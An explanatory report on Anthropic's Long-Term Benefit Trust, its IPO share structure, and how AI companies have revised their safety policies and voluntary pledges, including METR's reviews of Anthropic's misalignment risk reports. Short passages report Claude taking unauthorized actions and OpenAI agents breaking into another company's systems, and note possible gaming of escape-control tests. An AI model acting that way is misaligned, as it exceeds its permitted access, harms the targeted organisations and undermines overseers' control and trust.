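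Trust-appointed directors first became a majority of Anthropic's board on April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. The trust had gained the right to elect a majority about 17 months earlier. Anthropic announced the new majority, but outsiders had trouble identifying the other trust-appointed directors. For example, when the former White House official Chris Liddell joined the board in February, Anthropic had not said who appointed him, and outsiders could identify him as the trust's choice only by elimination.

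The trust's majority on the board lasted 38 days. Kreps resigned on May 22, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in an online discussion of the trust. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. The seat was still empty in early October, so the trust went at least four and a half months without the majority it was entitled to, apparently because it had not filled the seat.

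### How the trust could be changed

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to fix it. The 2023 design provided three ways to make important changes:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on them.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on them, but only until the trust could elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could impose them without the trustees' consent.

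Anthropic described the third route as a "failsafe" and said that the required supermajority would rise over time, but did not say how large it was. Under the charter that AI Lab Watch obtained, changing the trust's rights in the charter from November 2025 would require either 85% of all the general voting power, excluding the trust's own stock, or a combination of 75% of the founders' voting shares, half of the earliest investors' preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. Both options also required the agreement of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven that means six directors, so at least three of the four appointed by the trust would have had to vote for the change.

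That protection is strong, but it covered only the charter. The trust also has its own founding document, the trust agreement, and AI Lab Watch suspected that most of the stockholders' power over the trust came from that agreement. By September 2026 Anthropic had amended the charter, and loops found nothing in the new version that let other stockholders override the trust. If the failsafe still existed, it had to be in the trust agreement.

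On October 7, 2026, less than three weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, that agreement was still not public. A voting agreement that the trust appeared to have joined, and that could in principle have required it to appoint particular directors, was also not public. For three years, Anthropic had presented the trust as a central safeguard while outsiders could not check how easily investors could remove it. Nothing suggests that the unpublished terms were bad. The AI Lab Watch post's author later came to think the thresholds in the charter were very reasonable, but still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement or let a trusted outsider read it.

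### Five classes of stock

The prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
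| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust (one share) | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | None |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total, including the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |

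Only Class A stock is for sale to the public. Anthropic warns buyers that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Class N stock becomes Class A if its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has also set aside about 5% of its stock, or 846.8 million Class N shares, for its own Public Benefit Fund. These shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83.

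The Class F share was new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported beforehand that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. Seven people control the share: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority, so any four of them can cast 50.1% of the vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split the same way as the Class A votes, which would give public investors real influence.

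The founders keep the same share of the vote when the company issues more stock or when they give their own stock away. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give 80% of their holdings to charity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still more than half of the general votes.

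Founders can lose their place in the LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The Class F share expires if the number of remaining founders or their successors stays below three for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*. The trust's share has no expiry date.

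Founders often keep control of a company after it goes public. Lichtenberg, citing the finance professor Jay Ritter, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual in that its founders do not choose most of the board.

The founders did gain power over the board, however. In 2023 Anthropic had created a seat for a director elected by its newer investors, to make sure the board would hear their views "into the future". Before the listing, preferred stockholders elected one director and common stockholders elected two. The founders, with 50.1% of the vote, now choose all three. The trust kept its four seats.

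### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

The founders cannot use their 50.1% to elect or remove the trust's directors, because only the trust can do that. They also could not outnumber those directors by adding seats, because the prospectus defines the trust's directors as a majority of the authorized board.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders "with the employees" can also overrule the trust. The employees take part through Class E stock, which gives its holders a vote on specified protections in the company's structure, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

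The old thresholds for doing this cannot have carried over unchanged, because they relied on preferred shares, which investors normally exchange for common stock when a company goes public. A supermajority rule would also work differently now. If the threshold were still 85%, for example, the founders would start with 50.1% and need about 70% of the remaining votes, while nobody could reach 85% without them. The Class F share therefore protects the trust from hostile investors but makes it more vulnerable to the founders.

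Requiring the employees' support is a check on the founders, and potentially a good one, since the staff know more about the company's models than any outside investor does. But employees who own stock may lose money when the company holds back a product. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board within three days. Anthropic's employees might be more willing to side with a trust created to protect the mission, particularly if they joined because of that mission, but this has not been tested.

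### An example: a profitable model that the trust's directors want to withhold

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars, but tests leave some doubt about whether it could help people carry out serious cyberattacks. The four directors chosen by the trust want to withhold the model, but the founders want to release it.

Someone must first decide whether the question belongs to the board. Under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they cannot block the release, and it is unclear who can. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" to leave such decisions to the board. Management, which the founders run, would therefore decide by default. The trust's directors would have to learn of the doubts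 before the release and insist on a vote.

The board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, and the trustees can request information. But the executives who want to release a model also supervise the people who test it, a problem OpenAI's old board struggled with too.

If the four directors get a board vote and stay together, they win four to three. Delaware law puts the board in charge of a corporation's business, so it can order management to wait. If one of the four changes sides, the founders win. If one of the four seats is empty, as one was for much of 2026, the vote is tied, and under the charter in force in early October Amodei could have broken the tie in favor of release.

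If the board ordered a delay and Amodei refused, the directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but they could not take away his board seat, which belongs to the stockholders' side. He would presumably also keep his vote in the founders' LLC unless he was dismissed for cause. The other founders might threaten to leave with him, as OpenAI's staff did. But if five of the seven founders quit and no successors took their places, the founders' Class F share would expire after 90 days. The trust would then become the strongest power in the company, though the company might have lost many of its best researchers.

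The founders could instead try to persuade the trustees to replace the four directors. The trustees would not have to agree, and their financial independence from Anthropic is meant for this situation. The trustees could also strengthen the directors' position by publicly supporting them.

If persuasion failed, the founders could ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust. This would take time, during which the model would presumably stay unreleased, and the public would see Anthropic's leaders removing a safeguard to sell a model that its own directors thought unsafe. Customers such as banks might object. The embarrassment could deter the founders more than any voting threshold, though it would probably deter them less if a competitor had already released a similar model.

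Stockholders could sue over the lost profit, but they would probably fail because PBC directors have wide protection. If the trust's directors gave in, people whom the model might harm could not ask a court to make the directors resist.

The trust can therefore stop a release if its directors are well informed and united, and if the trustees support them. Its directors are in a stronger position than OpenAI's were in 2023 in one respect, because Anthropic's investors cannot vote them out and have known about the arrangement from the start. The arrangement does not reduce the dependence on staff.

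### Protection from investors, and from whom else

Gadinis regards the structure as protection from market pressure. The prospectus supports this view, as Anthropic warns in it that the company may make decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". Anthropic also says it has chosen not to develop commercially attractive models for generating images and video, so that it can use its computing power for research and safety. A fund manager who disliked that choice could sell the stock but not change the policy.

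Market pressure comes from customers as well as stockholders. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against about $131 billion in cash. The company has to earn most of that money from customers, whatever its voting rules are. Shielding the founders from investors helps the mission only as long as the founders are more devoted to it than the investors would be. Their charitable pledge reduces their financial interest in a high share price, but each would still keep stock worth about $4 billion.

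Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive who chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five still serving. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October 2026. The fifth seat is empty. The trustees are distinguished people with reputations to protect, which is a reason to expect some independence, but none of them made a career in AI safety.

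Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Both had left by spring 2024. Kingston thinks the trust still covers foreign policy and economic disruption well but has less expertise on the danger of losing control of AI systems, although Bernanke has endorsed a book that warns of this danger.

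Trustees can choose directors who will ask for a proper evaluation of a model without being able to evaluate it themselves. Narasimhan, for example, runs a company that must regularly decide whether a drug is safe enough to sell. But Anthropic designed the trust for extreme events, in which the directors may hear conflicting technical advice from executives with a stake in the answer. Without an expert of their own, the directors would find it hard to know when to overrule the executives.

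The trustees also have no fixed standard by which to judge the company, and the Associated Press noted that Anthropic has wide discretion in measuring its public benefit. The trust was intended to make the board more independent, but its power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent nominations and governance committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on that committee.

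### Jesse Fried's objection and the Ben & Jerry's board

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, objects to this kind of arrangement altogether. He argues that directors appointed to protect a mission answer to no one, and cites the failure of the independent board at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as evidence.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, they agreed to set up a separate board to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever controlled the finances and operations, and the board's independent directors could choose their own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and several US states sold their holdings in Unilever in response. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept supplying the territory. The board sued, and the two sides settled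 after a federal judge declined to block the deal while the case was pending. In 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had stopped it from speaking out about Gaza, which Unilever denied. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in 2025, saying that the brand had lost its independence.

The story supports Fried in one way, because the board took a stand whose costs fell on Unilever's stockholders, who could not vote the board's members out. But the board also lost most of what it fought for, and it lost because it had too little power rather than too little accountability. Unilever owned the business and could sell part of it.

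Anthropic's trust avoids the second problem because its directors sit on the company's main board and can outvote the others. But that power also makes it more exposed to Fried's criticism. The directors answer to the trustees, who can remove them, but the trustees answer mainly to one another. The trustees' one-year terms help only if they are willing to vote against their colleagues.

The outside check on the trustees is the power of the founders and employees to overrule them. From Fried's point of view, this is a useful remedy if the trustees act foolishly, but it is the biggest weakness in the design for anyone who wants the trust to restrain the founders. Everyone who can overrule the trust has an interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic could reduce this conflict by giving some of the power to a party with neither stock nor a job at the company, such as a court or a public official.

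### Since trading began

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. They opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offering price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Each founder's stake gained more than $3 billion that day.

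Eleven days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model. This early decision to slow down after the listing is some evidence that founders who are protected from investors will use that freedom to be cautious. The trust's ability to impose caution on unwilling founders remains untested.

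## Companies' own safety policies and how they have been changed

Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model. Such choices should follow from a company's safety policy, a public document that describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three have since revised their policies.

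### From a threshold to a decision

A safety policy pairs a capability threshold with a safeguard. The company tests each new model against the threshold, and someone decides whether the model has reached it and whether the safeguard is good enough.

Anthropic set a threshold for chemical and biological weapons because it worried about models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make such weapons. A model that reached the threshold needed a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3. These included classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the model's replies and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also had to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, more closely against theft.

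Anthropic has found it hard to determine risk by testing its models. In its account of its 2026 policy rewrite, it explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that the risk is high, either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic switched on the new protections in May 2025 and says it has applied the safeguards as a precaution in unclear cases.

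A company can also adopt a safeguard and then fail to apply it everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The public learned of this from a risk report Anthropic published that August.

The policies differ on who makes the final decision. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the chief executive or a delegate decides, although the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can step in. Under the policy that Anthropic followed until February 2026, its chief executive decided together with the executive in charge of the policy, called the "responsible scaling officer". Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigns approval to internal bodies such as its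 AGI Safety Council. Except for OpenAI's committee, everyone involved in these decisions answers to the company that wants to sell the model.

### What became of Anthropic's commitment to pause

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The table traces the changes using Anthropic's own log of the policy.

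| Version | Date | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic commits to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic tests models every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | It adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs and splits the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | It excludes all sophisticated insiders from the threats that Level 3 security must stop |
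| 3.0 | February 2026 | It drops the commitment to pause, and adds published goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | It makes clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | It revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

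The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026.

Some of the early changes followed from Anthropic's review of its own compliance. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The longer interval it then allowed between tests may well have produced better tests, but Anthropic was relaxing a rule it had broken, after assessing the consequences itself.

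In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its safety policy by amending a single footnote. It first had to meet the standard that same month.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy was a complete rewrite. It lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and separately a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals "rather than being hard commitments", and grades its own progress. One demanding and specific goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Because the goal was published,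 the public can at least see whether the company claims to have met it.

Anthropic kept only a conditional version of its commitment to pause. Time magazine reported that the company promised to delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or competitors to act. Politicians had turned against regulation. And the company could probably not meet the requirements for the most capable models on its own. It cited the RAND Corporation's judgment that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic added that defining the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy would have defeated their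 purpose. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes, it also mentioned "heightened competition".

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. The person who led the rewrite at Anthropic answered the critics in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The essay points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also concedes that many people had come to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that no Anthropic employee they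 had talked to had described the commitment as depending on what other companies did, and called the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive".

Both sides are partly right, but the timing supports the critics. The escape clause did exist, and it is better for a company to admit that a promise is impossible to keep than to pretend otherwise. However, Anthropic wrote that it had met the Level 3 requirements "at reasonable costs" and was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels, where the costs might be much greater. It therefore dropped the commitment before the commitment could force an expensive pause.

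### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's 2023 framework sorted risks into four levels. The company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to two. A model with "high" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, as a category in the framework. It said the new version focused more sharply on severe harm and that its tests could keep up with more frequent releases. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, because it had narrowed a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models without listing this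 among the changes.

The revision also added a clause saying that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

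The case for the clause is that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, OpenAI protects fewer people by holding back, and it loses customers. The conditions are also stricter than critics sometimes suggest. But OpenAI decides whether they are met, and the clause ties OpenAI's standards to those of the least careful company that can build a comparable model. If every leading company had such a clause, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry.

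The framework still has some effect, since its "critical" threshold was behind OpenAI's slower release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

### Google's framework and its weapons pledge

Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels", beyond which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In 2025 the company expanded the framework to cover risks from models that deceive their developers, and then from models that manipulate people or resist being shut down. But it has also argued that one company's safeguards have much less social value if others don't adopt them, so it has presented its strictest measures as ones the field should adopt together.

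Google's sharpest change was to its AI Principles, a separate document from its safety framework. The company published the principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. They listed applications Google would not pursue, including "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. On February 4, 2025, the day it published the second version of its safety framework, Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

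Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Human Rights Watch replied that the decision showed why voluntary principles were no substitute for binding law.

The old pledge was clear enough that an outsider could tell if Google broke it, but almost any military contract could satisfy the new wording, depending on how the company interprets international law. Other companies also relaxed their restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among companies that had earlier banned military uses, and its reviewers flagged the industry's turn to military AI as an emerging risk.

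### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's rewrite did add a requirement that the company publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review it. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) from August covers models up to July 15 and deals with three dangers: misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend), AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

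On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack the ability to do serious harm undetected, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

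The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

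METR relied mostly on the first layer of the argument, which gets weaker as models become more capable. If the other layers don't improve, the same review of a later model could lead to the opposite conclusion.

METR has also reviewed the risk that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Anthropic's threshold for this risk is AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR thought Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR reviewed the risk again in November with much more access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed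 the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the announcement, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic made the announcement in an amendment to its share prospectus, where investors can sue over misleading statements. Securities law may therefore have encouraged more candor than the safety policy could have alone.

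Anthropic has given outside reviewers more access than its policy requires. In October it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team and agreed not to veto their risk analysis, as Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

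Reviewers are also limited at present because they lack a settled standard to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that nobody has an agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies may be training models to do well on the tests themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Dario Amodei's comparison of METR's role with that of banking supervisors, arguing that banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can punish them.

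### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) compares nine companies, though less closely than METR studied one. Reviewers graded each company on 37 indicators in six areas, using American school grades with a top mark of 4.3. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
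| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

The other six companies received lower grades. Meta received a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades.

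All three leading companies scored lowest on existential safety, which concerns their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and highest on sharing information. These scores fit the policy revisions, in which companies have promised more disclosure and fewer firm limits. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

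eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. A company that writes a lot about safety gives reviewers more to credit, and the institute wants stricter limits on AI than most of the industry does. The companies' ranking is probably more informative than the difference between a C and a C+.

### Models held back and training delayed

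Companies have still restrained themselves after weakening their safety promises. Amodei recalled in *CEO Speaker Series*, a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. The company had no safety policy at the time. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after Claude took unauthorized actions. OpenAI also announced a pause after its agents broke into another company's systems. The August risk report revealed an internal Anthropic model, known only as Model 2, that the company has no plans to release.

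Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was holding itself "to a higher standard of safety", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. More than 100 technical staff moved from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier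 Claude model pretraining to January*.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. The transfer of so many staff also suggests that Anthropic did more than relabel a gap in its schedule as a pause.

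In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of the effect of Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run. In the group's model, the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic has not paused its research, so its staff can keep developing better methods in the meantime. Its competitors have not stopped either.

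Anthropic made a second promise that may achieve more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer is so inadequate that it nearly left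 him speechless.

These figures come from models of a process that nobody has yet observed, so we can have little confidence in the exact numbers. The contrast between a company's loss and the public's gain is more reliable. A company can give up a large part of its lead and still gain only a few days for the rest of the world. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he is probably right.

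Anthropic concludes that the whole industry has to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or release of models above certain thresholds unless safety improved to match, which is close to what Anthropic once promised to do alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar argument by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the automation of AI research across all companies.

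## Pledges made to governments, from 2023 to the White House accord of 2026

Leading AI companies have made several voluntary promises to governments since 2023. These promises ought to be harder to drop than a company's own safety policy, which it can rewrite without asking anyone, because a president or minister has vouched for them in public and competitors have accepted the same burden. Enough time has passed to compare the early promises with what the companies did.

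### Eight commitments to the Biden White House

On July 21, 2023, President Joe Biden announced that seven companies had made eight commitments on AI. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight others, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangerous behavior before release, with help from outside experts
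- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a recording or image
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

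An outsider could check some of these commitments, such as the promise to publish a model's limitations. Others, such as the promise to prioritize a field of research, were so loose that a company could hardly break them. None had a deadline. The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best on the market at the time.

Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* welcomed the document but found it vague about accountability, enforcement and timelines. The commitments were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", which could take a long time in the United States. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told Common Dreams that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory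 Fallacy with AI*, Linda Griffin, then in charge of public policy at Mozilla, called the agreement a good but small first step.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each of the sixteen companies had met them. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest. The weakest category was the protection of model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies scoring zero.

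These scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would score zero, even though it has a good reason for silence, since describing its defenses might help a thief. But if no outsider can tell whether a company has kept its promise, the promise is worth little to the public. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose verifiable information about how they meet their commitments.

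A high score also does not show that a pledge changed a company's behavior. OpenAI might have tested its models and published their weaknesses without one. Researchers studying Responsible Care could at least compare members with companies that had not joined.

### Seoul and its deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more precise. Sixteen companies signed them in May 2024 at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signers included Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea.

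Each company promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to define the level at which the company would consider severe risks intolerable and explain how it would keep the risks from its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. In effect, twenty companies had promised to pause under conditions that each chose for itself.

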